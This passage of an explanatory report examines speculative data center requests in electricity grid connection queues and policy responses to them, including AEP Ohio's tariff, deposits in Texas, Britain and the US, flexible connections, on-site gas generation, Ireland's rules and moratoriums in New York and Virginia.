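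Little of the requested capacity is running yet. Construction was under way at the 21 large US sites that the IEA mapped, but developers had built at most half of the planned capacity there, so the share for a whole queue must be far lower.

The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned projects. The estimate covers only delay, and the delayed projects may still open. Some of the other four-fifths may also be late or fail for other reasons, such as having no customer, even where the grid has spare capacity.

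Power plants have a longer record of queue withdrawals than data centers do. If data centers withdrew at the same rate as US power plants, almost 80%, Britain would get about 15 GW of its 73 GW. But a data center earns far more per megawatt than a solar farm, so it can afford a grid bill that a solar farm could not. On the other hand, data center developers have more locations to choose from than wind developers, which makes duplicate requests easier. The power plant rate is also a share of projects, not of gigawatts.

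### What happened at AEP Ohio

The clearest test comes from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, which stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it could not keep up with requests. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2025, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025 the state regulator approved a special tariff (a set of prices and contract terms) for data centers above 25 MW.

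Developers already in line had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study, or they would move to the back. The law firm Vorys puts the fee at $10,000 to $100,000. Those who paid then received a service plan and a contract to sign. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports the capacity left at each step.

| Step | Capacity left | Share of the original 30 GW |
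|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | More than 30 GW | 100% |
| Developer pays for a study | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | 43% |
| Developer signs a contract (by February 2026) | 5.6 GW | 19% |

The study fee removed 17 GW of requests. A developer with a serious project worth billions of dollars would be unlikely to drop it over $100,000, so most of those requests were probably duplicates or projects with little chance of being built. The contract removed another 7.4 GW, but the reasons are less clear because its demanding terms could have deterred serious developers too.

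The contract lasts 12 years, including a period of up to four years in which the minimum payments rise. After that period, the customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it. For example, at a hypothetical price of $100,000 per megawatt a year, a 300 MW site that draws only 150 MW would pay for 255 MW, or $25.5 million a year. Leaving early costs three years of payments, which would be $76.5 million for this site.

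The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes the company's view that the tariff filtered out "speculative or uncertain" projects, as intended. That is probably true of many of them, but some of the developers who withdrew may be building in another state, and others may have had sound projects but too little cash. The drop to 19% reflects how much capacity developers would commit to on these terms in this territory, which could be less than they will build overall.

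The much-quoted 5.6 GW also excludes the 12.2 GW of data center agreements that AEP Ohio signed before the tariff took effect. The utility now has 17.9 GW under contract. If the original 30 GW did not include the older projects, developers have signed for about 42% of the capacity they requested. Some of the signed capacity may not open. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) puts data center demand in Ohio at roughly 600 MW today and at up to 3.7 GW in 2030, based on signed agreements.

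Forecasters still disagree about how to count such projects. In early February 2026, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argued that AEP Ohio's 13 GW forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high because it treated requests as guaranteed demand, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Days later, the company reported 5.6 GW of signed contracts, well below the 9.7 GW that the manufacturers would have accepted, and said that PJM would use the new figure in its grid planning.

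The British survey, the Ohio contracts and the power plant record suggest that developers will build between a fifth and two-fifths of a typical queue. For Britain's 73 GW, that is 15 to 29 GW. If those sites drew 60% of their requested capacity at the busiest hour, the adjusted ratio would be between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with a plain ratio of 1.6. This range is a rough judgment, and the share built could easily be lower where joining the queue costs almost nothing.

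### How much developers have to put down

Regulators in several places now ask for money before they let a project hold its place in the queue. The next table applies the amounts in Ofgem's consultation and in an order by the US federal regulator FERC to a 300 MW data center. SPP is the system operator for a group of central US states.

| Market | Amount for 300 MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPP | Up to $335,000 | Application fee and study deposits |
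| Spain | €12 million | €40,000 per MW |
| Texas | $15 million | $50,000 per MW |
| Georgia (US) | $21 million | About $70,000 per MW |
| Great Britain (proposed) | £71–214 million | £237,500–712,500 per MW |

The rules for returning the money differ, so the amounts are only roughly comparable. Ofgem understands that Spain's deposit has had a limited effect on the data center queue there, and the schemes in Texas and Georgia are too new to judge.

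### Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires the utility commission to set connection standards for sites above 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections*. Under the law, a developer must pay for a study and show that it controls the land and has funding for the project. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. This would not reveal the duplicates in the four-state example, because only one of those requests would be in Texas.

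On 18 June 2026 the commission approved the group studies. Developers must post the $50,000 per megawatt to take part, and ERCOT gives priority to projects that are further along, according to GridBeyond's *PUCT and FERC set out processes for data center connections*. If every Batch Zero project paid, the total would be about $10 billion. That 200 GW could still qualify suggests the entry conditions were not strict enough to produce a realistic list.

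Governor Greg Abbott then paused new data center connections on 3 August and ordered an audit of the queue. Developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities may lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Disclosing owners can reveal whether one developer is behind several company names. ERCOT officials later clarified that the audit covers only the Batch Zero projects. They had already planned spot checks on these projects, and the order moved the checks ahead of the grid study.

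ERCOT aimed to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). In mid-November, state environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Those permits are separate from grid approval, so the resumed reviews do not mean that ERCOT has cleared any projects. Before the audit, ERCOT expected to open applications for the group after Batch Zero in the summer of 2027 and publish Batch Zero's transmission plan that fall, according to Utility Dive.

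### Great Britain

Ofgem has proposed a much larger deposit, which it calls a commitment fee. A developer would have to guarantee the whole amount when it accepts a connection offer. It would get the money back when its connection goes live and lose it if it dropped the project. The fee would apply to data centers of 40 MW or more, including those already in the queue. Projects below 50 MW make up 2% of the queue's data center capacity, so the threshold would exempt many small developers but little of the capacity.

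Developers would also have to show along the way that they have a credible customer or user, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and enough money and technical skill to finish. A project that failed a check could lose its place in the queue. Companies that plan to run their own data center would face different checks from those that plan to lease or sell it.

Ofgem tested the fee on a hypothetical 100 MW project with an annual return of 14.7%. The return falls to 14.5% if the project pays the lowest fee and connects in 2029. It falls to 13.0% if the project pays the highest fee and connects in 2035, because the developer's money is tied up for longer. The fee would therefore reduce returns more for a good project far back in the queue than for one near the front, unless it also led projects ahead to drop out.

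Ofgem acknowledges that once a developer has paid the full amount, it has less reason to keep checking whether its project still makes sense, and it would lose the money by leaving the queue. A fee that rose over time would make developers reconsider repeatedly, and more respondents to an earlier consultation supported it. Ofgem preferred the single payment mainly because it deters weak projects at the start and is simpler to run.

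A parallel reform would reduce the security that developers already post against the cost of grid works. In a sample of 19 data centers, Ofgem found that the median security required under the current method is 7.9%, apparently of the project's capital cost. The reformed method would require at most 0.4% when the developer accepts its offer. Some developers could therefore guarantee less in total than they do now, even with the new fee. The consultation closed on 16 September 2026, and Ofgem said it would decide later in the year.

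### The US federal rules

FERC chose to deal with each grid operator separately instead of writing one national rule. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, issued on 18 June 2026, gave PJM 60 days to defend its existing rules for large loads or explain how it would change them. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) argues that this approach carries less risk of lawsuits than a national rule.

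The order suggests treating new sites of at least 50 MW as large loads if they connect above 69 kilovolts. For these sites, FERC wants clear application and study procedures, and a standard agreement that makes the customer pay for grid upgrades. PJM's response was due by 17 August. Any new rules will mostly affect future agreements, because FERC does not want to disrupt existing ones, so they will do less to remove projects already waiting than the British proposal would.

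FERC has also approved study deposits at SPP, which it expects to discourage speculative requests. Ohio's experience partly supports that view, since a fee of at most $100,000 removed more than half of the requested capacity. But a fee that size would not stop a land developer who hopes to sell a connected site for tens of millions of dollars.

### The case for taking the queue more seriously

A planner who discounts requests too heavily may build too little. Forecasts of AI's growth have often been too low, and the surge in British applications exceeded even the most ambitious demand forecasts, according to Ofgem's *Demand Connections Call for Input* (2026). In one year, the Chicago-area utility ComEd raised its forecast of extra demand by 2040 from 5 to 11 GW. These figures partly reflect the same inflated requests, but actual data center demand in ComEd's territory had also been growing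 by 27% a year.

The IEA also reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and it expects that spending to rise by a further 75% in 2026. It projects that shipments of AI chips will more than double by 2030, and those chips will need power somewhere. In Houston, the utility CenterPoint expects its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*).

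This evidence makes strong growth likely, but it doesn't show that every request is credible. Chip sales limit how many data centers can open worldwide, but they are little help in predicting which of four competing utilities will get one. Data center electricity consumption grew 17% in 2025, yet developers could still abandon most of today's queue.

Filters can also delay good projects. BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300,000 per megawatt, six times the Texas deposit. The estimate came out three days after the governor's order, before ERCOT had explained how it would carry out the audit.

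Another objection is that deposits favor wealthy companies. AEP Ohio's *Data center tariff* normally requires a customer to provide collateral equal to half of its minimum payments over the whole contract, but it exempts customers that have both a high credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. For the hypothetical 300 MW site, the collateral would be $153 million, ignoring the lower payments in the first years. A company with a high credit rating and more than $1.53 billion in cash would post nothing, while a smaller competitor with an equally good project would have to post the full amount.

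Rich companies can also afford to keep filing duplicates. If all four utilities in the 500 MW example charged the Texas rate, the developer would put down $25 million with each and could lose at most $75 million on the three requests it abandons. That is less than half a percent of the $20–25 billion the data center would cost, including its computers, and getting power a few months earlier could easily be worth more. Britain's proposed fee would be harder to ignore, at £356 million or more for three abandoned requests. A land developer with no customer would find it harder to pay either amount.

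### Who pays if the data centers do not arrive

Regulated utilities usually recover the cost of a new line from their customers over several decades. If a line is built for a data center that never opens, the utility's other customers normally pay the share the data center would have paid.

Suppose a utility's existing customers have a peak demand of 5,000 MW and pay $500 million a year for the grid. The utility builds a $600 million line for a 500 MW data center, which adds $60 million a year to the cost of the grid for 40 years. All customers share the total in proportion to their demand.

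| Outcome | Data center pays per year | Other customers' extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| It opens at full size | $51 million | $9 million |
| It never opens but pays for 85% of its capacity | $44 million | $16 million |
| It never opens and has no contract | Nothing | $60 million |

A minimum-payment contract protects the other customers well while it lasts, but after 12 years the line still has 28 years of costs left. If the developer leaves early and pays three years of charges, the other customers receive about $132 million toward a $600 million line. The loss is smaller if another data center can use the line, which is more likely in an established cluster than at a remote site.

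Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Groups representing cooperatives and city-owned utilities warned that their members could have to pay for upgrades even if the expected demand does not appear. Members far from the data centers could also have to pay, because PJM spreads part of the cost of large lines over its whole region.

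An inflated demand forecast can cost customers money even if nobody builds a power line. Grid operators such as PJM pay power stations to be available at peak demand, and they buy more of this capacity when the forecast is higher. The Ohio manufacturers accuse AEP Ohio of inflating its numbers to drive up these payments.

To limit the risk in Texas, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires large customers to contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them. Some companies go further. Microsoft has said it will pay for all the energy infrastructure for a planned 2 GW data center in Pecos, Texas. Such an offer removes most of the risk for other customers, but few developers can match it. A payment for the direct connection may not cover upgrades elsewhere on the shared grid.

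## Ways to connect data centers before the grid is expanded

Even if every speculative project left the queue, the serious ones would still wait years for lines and transformers. Some of these projects can open sooner by using less grid power when demand is high, generating their own power, or choosing a place where the grid already has spare capacity.

### Flexible connections

With an ordinary, or "firm", connection, the grid company must be able to supply a site's full capacity at any hour. With a flexible connection, the customer agrees to draw less power at certain times and usually gets connected sooner in return. Norris, Profeta and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, that the slowest and most expensive upgrades tend to be those needed for the hours when the grid is most stressed. A site that draws less power in those hours may be able to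 connect before the grid company finishes the upgrades, and the requirement to cut back can end when they are complete.

How often the site has to cut its power use depends on whether power lines or generation are in short supply. If the limit is a line, as in the earlier example of three data centers on two lines, one site might have to cut only after a line fails, perhaps for a few hours in several years. If the region is short of generation, the site has to cut on the hottest afternoons and coldest evenings of every year.

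The operator can cut the data center's electricity demand in several ways. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, so the operator can pause a run and lose only the work since the last save. Less urgent jobs, such as processing a large set of documents, can run at night. Some work can move to another data center if that one has idle computers and a copy of the data. The operator can also run chips more slowly at a lower voltage, or reduce cooling and let the halls get a little warmer for an hour or two.

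Answering users' requests is harder to postpone than training a model. A site that mostly runs finished models therefore has less work it can delay than one that trains them, although it may be able to send requests to other sites. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate from the research institute EPRI that 60% of an AI model's yearly energy use goes to answering requests and about 30% to training.

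Batteries or generators let a data center draw less power from the grid while its computers keep running normally. Most batteries last a few hours. Diesel generators can run as long as they have fuel, but pollution rules often limit their use outside emergencies.

### The Duke University study

Most grids have spare capacity for most of the year because their owners built them to meet demand in a few extreme hours. Norris and colleagues found that average demand on 22 large US grids was between 43% and 61% of the peak, with a mean of 53%. At 53%, a grid with a 40 GW peak would supply about 21 GW on average.

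To estimate how much new demand could use this room, the researchers used hourly data from 2016 to 2024 for the 22 grids, which serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each grid's supply in summer and winter was limited to its highest demand for that season in those years. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the seasonal limit as energy the new customers would have to give up. They adjusted the size of the new load until the energy given up reached a chosen share of the new load's maximum annual use.

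Suppose new data centers add 4 GW of demand to the 40 GW grid. When existing customers draw 30 GW, the total is 34 GW and nobody has to cut their use. When existing customers draw 38 GW, the total would be 42 GW, so the data centers cut 2 GW, half of their demand. They have to shut down completely only when existing demand reaches 40 GW.

| Share of yearly energy the new load gives up | New load the 22 grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
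|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals a full shutdown of 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, it is an average cut of about a quarter of the new load's power. In 88% of the hours with a cut, the new load still gets at least half of its power.

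The cuts grow quickly as more sites connect. Connecting the first 76 GW, about 10% of peak demand, requires cuts during 1% of the hours in a year. At 215 GW, or 29% of the peak, some cut is needed during 20% of the hours. Flexible connections therefore suit the first sites on a grid better than later ones, and each new flexible site can lengthen the cuts for existing ones.

At the 0.5% level, the study finds room for 18 GW in PJM's territory and 10 GW in Texas, the markets with the largest pipelines. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030. In Texas, they would add 24 GW if developers built only a fifth of the 200 GW in ERCOT's first group study and those sites drew 60% of the power they requested at the peak.

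The study also does not model how quickly power stations can start or change their output, and it leaves out the power lines. A substation in Virginia can overload even when PJM has plenty of idle generation, and only a simulation of the whole network would show where that happens. The researchers warn that the results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grids can add.

The study leaves out the reserve that grids keep above their highest past demand, which makes its estimate too low. It also applies the summer limit to spring and autumn, when many power stations close for maintenance, and this probably makes the estimate too high. The hours in the table are averages over nine years, so a site could face far longer cuts in a year with a severe winter.

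The IEA estimates that more flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW in connection queues worldwide. Data centers are only part of that total.

### What the cuts cost a data center

A 1 GW data center running at full power all year uses 8,760 GWh. If it has to cut its draw by half for 80 hours, it uses 500 MW less during those hours, or 40 GWh in total. That is 0.46% of its annual energy, the same reduction as shutting down for 40 hours.

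If a 1 GW data center can open a year earlier by accepting power cuts, it gains 8,760 GWh of operation. At about 40 GWh a year, the cuts would take 219 years to cancel that gain. If the site costs $40 billion, the low end of the IEA's range, and the cost is spread over five years, the operation lost to cuts is worth about $37 million a year, compared with $8 billion for the year gained.

How much power the site frees for other users depends on how the contract defines the cut. If the site normally draws 600 MW, halving its actual draw frees 300 MW, or 24 GWh over the 80 hours. Capping it at half its capacity frees only 100 MW, or 8 GWh. The two sides therefore have to agree on what the site would have drawn without the cut.

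The site would need 1,000 MWh of batteries to keep every computer running through a two-hour cut, and five times as much for a ten-hour cut. Using diesel generators for all 80 hours would emit roughly 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as well as nitrogen oxides that worsen the air for people living nearby.

Developers' main objection to cutting demand is the risk to their customers. A cloud company that promises 99.9% availability can interrupt a service for less than nine hours a year. In a building with several tenants, the owner doesn't control the computers and has to agree with each tenant on who reduces power use and who gets paid. Norris and colleagues add that payments for cutting demand have usually been too small to justify the effort. An earlier connection is a much bigger reward, so developers might now accept cuts they were reluctant to make in the past.

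### Trials, contracts and emergency duties

The published trials are small. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI tested its software on 256 AI chips at a commercial data center in Phoenix and cut their power use by 25% for three hours while keeping each job within an agreed limit on delay. A cluster of that size draws a few hundred kilowatts at most. A 300 MW campus is about a thousand times larger, so the trial supports the method but does not show how well it works at full scale.

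In August 2025 Google signed agreements with two US utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI work when demand on their grids is high. Google had already postponed less urgent computing during grid emergencies in several countries. Bitcoin miners in Texas have gone further. One has at times cut its demand by 95%, which is easier for a miner because no users are waiting for a response.

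Grid operators have begun to offer flexible connections as a standard service. In June, the federal regulator approved one for the central US states (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). It lets data centers connect quickly, but SPP, the grid operator, can cut their service when the grid is strained. *400 wind projects stuck at DOD* (Utility Dive, 2026) reports that California regulators told the state's three big utilities in October to consider flexible demand more explicitly, and that one regulator said this could reduce connection delays.

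PJM proposed a plan that would have let it cut supply to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). A grid operator may therefore find it easier to offer flexibility as a choice than to impose it on some customers.

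PJM has since proposed to study large loads and new power stations in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). This would help a data center whose connection depends on a power station waiting in a separate queue. Other operators' filings focus on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs.

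*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) finds that large technology companies and utilities are both willing to negotiate but lack common operating guidelines. A utility has to know that a site will cut its demand when told to, because a line could overload if it doesn't. The utility also has to prevent many sites from dropping off the grid or returning at the same instant, which could cause the same kind of disturbance as the mass disconnections in Virginia. Automatic controls can deal with both problems if the utility tests them before the site opens.

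An emergency duty to cut power use is a last resort and does not earn the customer an earlier connection. The Texas law of June 2025 requires new sites of at least 75 MW to be ready to cut their power use, or switch to backup generators, when the grid is close to rolling blackouts. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports an early case in which the state's order requires the data center to cut its power use quickly in a grid emergency and limits its participation in programs that pay customers for reducing demand.

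A flexible connection reduces the power a data center draws from the grid at peak demand and shortens its wait to connect. The pipeline of requested capacity stays the same size, because the developer still requests full capacity for normal hours. It could grow if faster connections attract more developers.

### On-site power

A developer that cannot get enough power from the grid can generate its own on site. In June 2026 the IEA counted 47 GW of planned gas projects at US data centers, about as much as Great Britain's peak demand. Satellite images showed that developers had started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

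Those figures probably overstate how many data centers can run without the grid, since on-site plants need spare generators. If the 15 to 27 GW is generator capacity, and that capacity exceeds demand by 30% to 70%, it could supply sites that need 9 to 21 GW in total.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the IEA's work, gives 70 GW of proposed on-site capacity, with only 5.6 GW under construction. The 70 GW may include sources other than gas, and the 5.6 GW may leave out sites where developers have only cleared the land. Most of this capacity still seems to be at an early stage.

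Gas turbines are the usual choice for a large site. A simple turbine burns gas to turn a generator and can start within minutes. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They come in small units that a developer can add as the site grows, though they usually cost more per kilowatt.

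Batteries only store power, so they can't replace a grid connection on their own. They can power a site during a short outage and help on-site gas plants handle sudden swings in demand. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. It also reports that a data center operator has signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by stored energy, four times the size of the previous record.

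Some developers want on-site power only until the grid is ready. Norris and colleagues describe a product from the energy company Enchanted Rock that powers a site in the meantime and then becomes its backup. Rented or secondhand generators can work well for this, because the developer doesn't have to use them for decades to recover the cost.

New turbines may arrive too late to help. The developer of the 300 MW campus described earlier applies in January 2027, has its halls ready in January 2031 and gets grid power in October 2033. A turbine takes about five years to deliver. If the developer orders one on the day it applies, the turbine arrives in January 2032 and saves at most 21 months. If it waits until it signs the grid contract in July 2028, the turbine arrives three months before the grid connection. For the same reason, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster route for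 data centers at scale.

### Reliability, cost and emissions on site

A small group of generators needs a large reserve. Suppose the 300 MW campus runs constantly on 50 MW generators, each independently out of service 5% of the time.

| Generators | Capacity above demand | Hours a year with less than 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | About 2,320 |
| 8 | 33% | About 51 |
| 9 | 50% | About 6 |
| 10 | 67% | About half an hour |

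This helps explain why the IEA expects on-site gas plants to need so much spare capacity. The risk is higher than the table shows because the generators can fail together. They may all depend on one gas pipeline, for example. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and equipment while millions of customers lost power. Diesel tanks or a second pipeline reduce this risk at extra cost.

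At an assumed price of $2,000 per kilowatt, generators for the campus, including a reserve of 30% to 70%, would cost between $780 million and $1.02 billion. Excluding fuel, that is 5% to 9% of the $12 billion to $15 billion cost of the whole campus. Many AI companies would probably pay that to open a year or two earlier. The cost matters more if the plant is permanent, because the site then competes for decades with data centers that buy cheaper power from the grid.

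A simple gas turbine emits about 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a combined-cycle plant about 0.35 tonnes. If the campus drew 60% of its capacity on average, it would emit about 790,000 tonnes a year with simple turbines or 550,000 with a combined-cycle plant. Gas-fed fuel cells emit about as much carbon dioxide as a combined-cycle plant but very little nitrogen oxide. In most markets, grid power also comes partly from gas and coal, as developers point out, but a grid can become cleaner while the campus is still using the same turbines.

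Residents near a gas-powered campus also have to live with its noise and exhaust. Turbines are in short supply, and grid planners are concerned that the ones developers buy for their own sites may delay power stations that would have served everyone.

The effect of on-site generators on the pipeline depends on whether the site also connects to the grid. A campus that never connects requests no grid capacity, so it isn't counted in the pipeline-to-peak ratio. One that uses generators only until its connection is ready can start operating sooner, but its full request still counts. One that keeps its generators after connecting can run them at the peak to draw less from the grid, but planners still have to reserve its full capacity if it expects the grid to take over whenever the generators fail. The IEA says most data centers prefer to connect to the grid, so campuses that never connect will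 probably stay uncommon.

### Ireland's connection policy

To connect to the grid in Ireland, a large new data center now has to provide generators or batteries that match its requested capacity, at the site or nearby, and they have to take part in the electricity market. Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted this policy in December 2025. Grid companies also have to consider whether the proposed location is short of capacity.

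A data center with a 100 MW connection would need 100 MW of generators or storage. The policy also requires additional renewable energy equal to 80% of its yearly use. If the site draws 60 MW on average, 80% of its yearly use is about 420 GWh, which would take around 160 MW of onshore wind turbines running at an average of 30% of capacity. The wind farm can be elsewhere in Ireland, and its output only has to match the site's use over the year, so on a calm winter evening the site still depends on other power stations.

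Developers object that Ireland's rule makes building there more expensive than in countries where they only pay for a connection. The rule also means they have to buy turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else. The case for it is that data centers already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and without new supply their growth would leave less for homes and other businesses. Climate campaigners object that the generators will mostly burn gas. The renewable requirement partly addresses this, but not during hours with little wind.

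The policy adds supply that can run at the peak, so the region's generation keeps up with demand. It does not itself reduce what a site draws, and a local line may still need reinforcement. It may also reduce the number of proposed projects by deterring developers who have no plan for a power plant, much as deposits do elsewhere.

### Incentives to build where the grid has room

Governments can also make well-placed sites cheaper or quicker to develop. In November 2025 the British government announced electricity discounts for data centers in selected AI Growth Zones, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more than the lines to England can carry. A site that draws 100 MW all year would save about £21 million a year, or roughly 2% of Ofgem's estimate of the cost of building a 100 MW data center.

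A saving of that size might sway a developer choosing between two similar sites, but it is unlikely to outweigh a wait that is several years longer. Maps of substations with spare capacity, along with firm dates for connecting to them, could influence developers more. Developers have put most large US sites near cities, which suggests that cheap power in remote places has not been enough to attract them.

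Residents may object to data centers even where the grid has spare capacity. In February 2026, communities in Johor, a major data center hub in Malaysia, protested against the amount of water the sites use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. A government that directs data centers to places based only on spare electricity can put them where water is scarce.

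Steering data centers to less crowded areas barely changes the total capacity planned nationally, since developers still plan the same buildings. It lowers the ratio of planned capacity to peak demand in crowded areas and raises it elsewhere. Data centers that use existing spare capacity also connect sooner, as in the earlier example, where three data centers at three substations needed no new line.

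### Moratoriums

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year. The governor's press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire), says the state will use the time to write rules that protect the environment and electricity customers. The pause applies to sites above 50 MW that do not yet have permits, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). The state also plans rules on how data centers can supply their own energy.

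Hughes reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026) that the legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but the governor chose to act separately. Hochul said that data center development "threatens to hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources" (ABC7 New York, *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers*, 2026). She also wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers, which would make New York less attractive to them after the pause ends.

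Business groups warned that Governor Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York, and she replied that officials needed time to develop a regulatory framework (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Developers can move a project, with its jobs and tax payments, to a neighboring state. If they move it to Pennsylvania, the demand moves to the grid run by PJM, which already expects rapid growth.

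The pause may delay many projects by less than a year. It applies to permits, so a developer can probably keep its place in the grid queue. In the earlier example, the halls of the 300 MW campus were ready two years and nine months before the grid connection, so the campus could get its permits a year later and still open on the same day. A project with a substation ready to supply it would be delayed by the whole year.

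Flexible connections would be an alternative to New York's data center moratorium. Norris and colleagues estimate that the state's grid could take 4 GW of new load, enough for eighty sites of 50 MW, if that load gave up 0.5% of its yearly energy. But flexible connections wouldn't address residents' other concerns about water use, noise and who pays for new lines. Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, reports vocal opposition at local meetings and in state capitols across the country.

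Grid companies sometimes want a pause too. AEP Ohio's pause held back new connections, but the pipeline of planned projects shrank only after the utility ended the pause and asked developers for money. New York's pause could also fail to shrink the pipeline if developers expect it to end on time and keep their plans.

A longer ban is more likely to lead developers to build elsewhere. In October 2026 a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's *Microsoft signs 20-year power deal with Indiana utility NiSource*. If it became law, it would stop growth in the largest cluster of data centers, and other states would have to meet much of the demand. Data centers already running in Virginia would still draw as much power at the peak.
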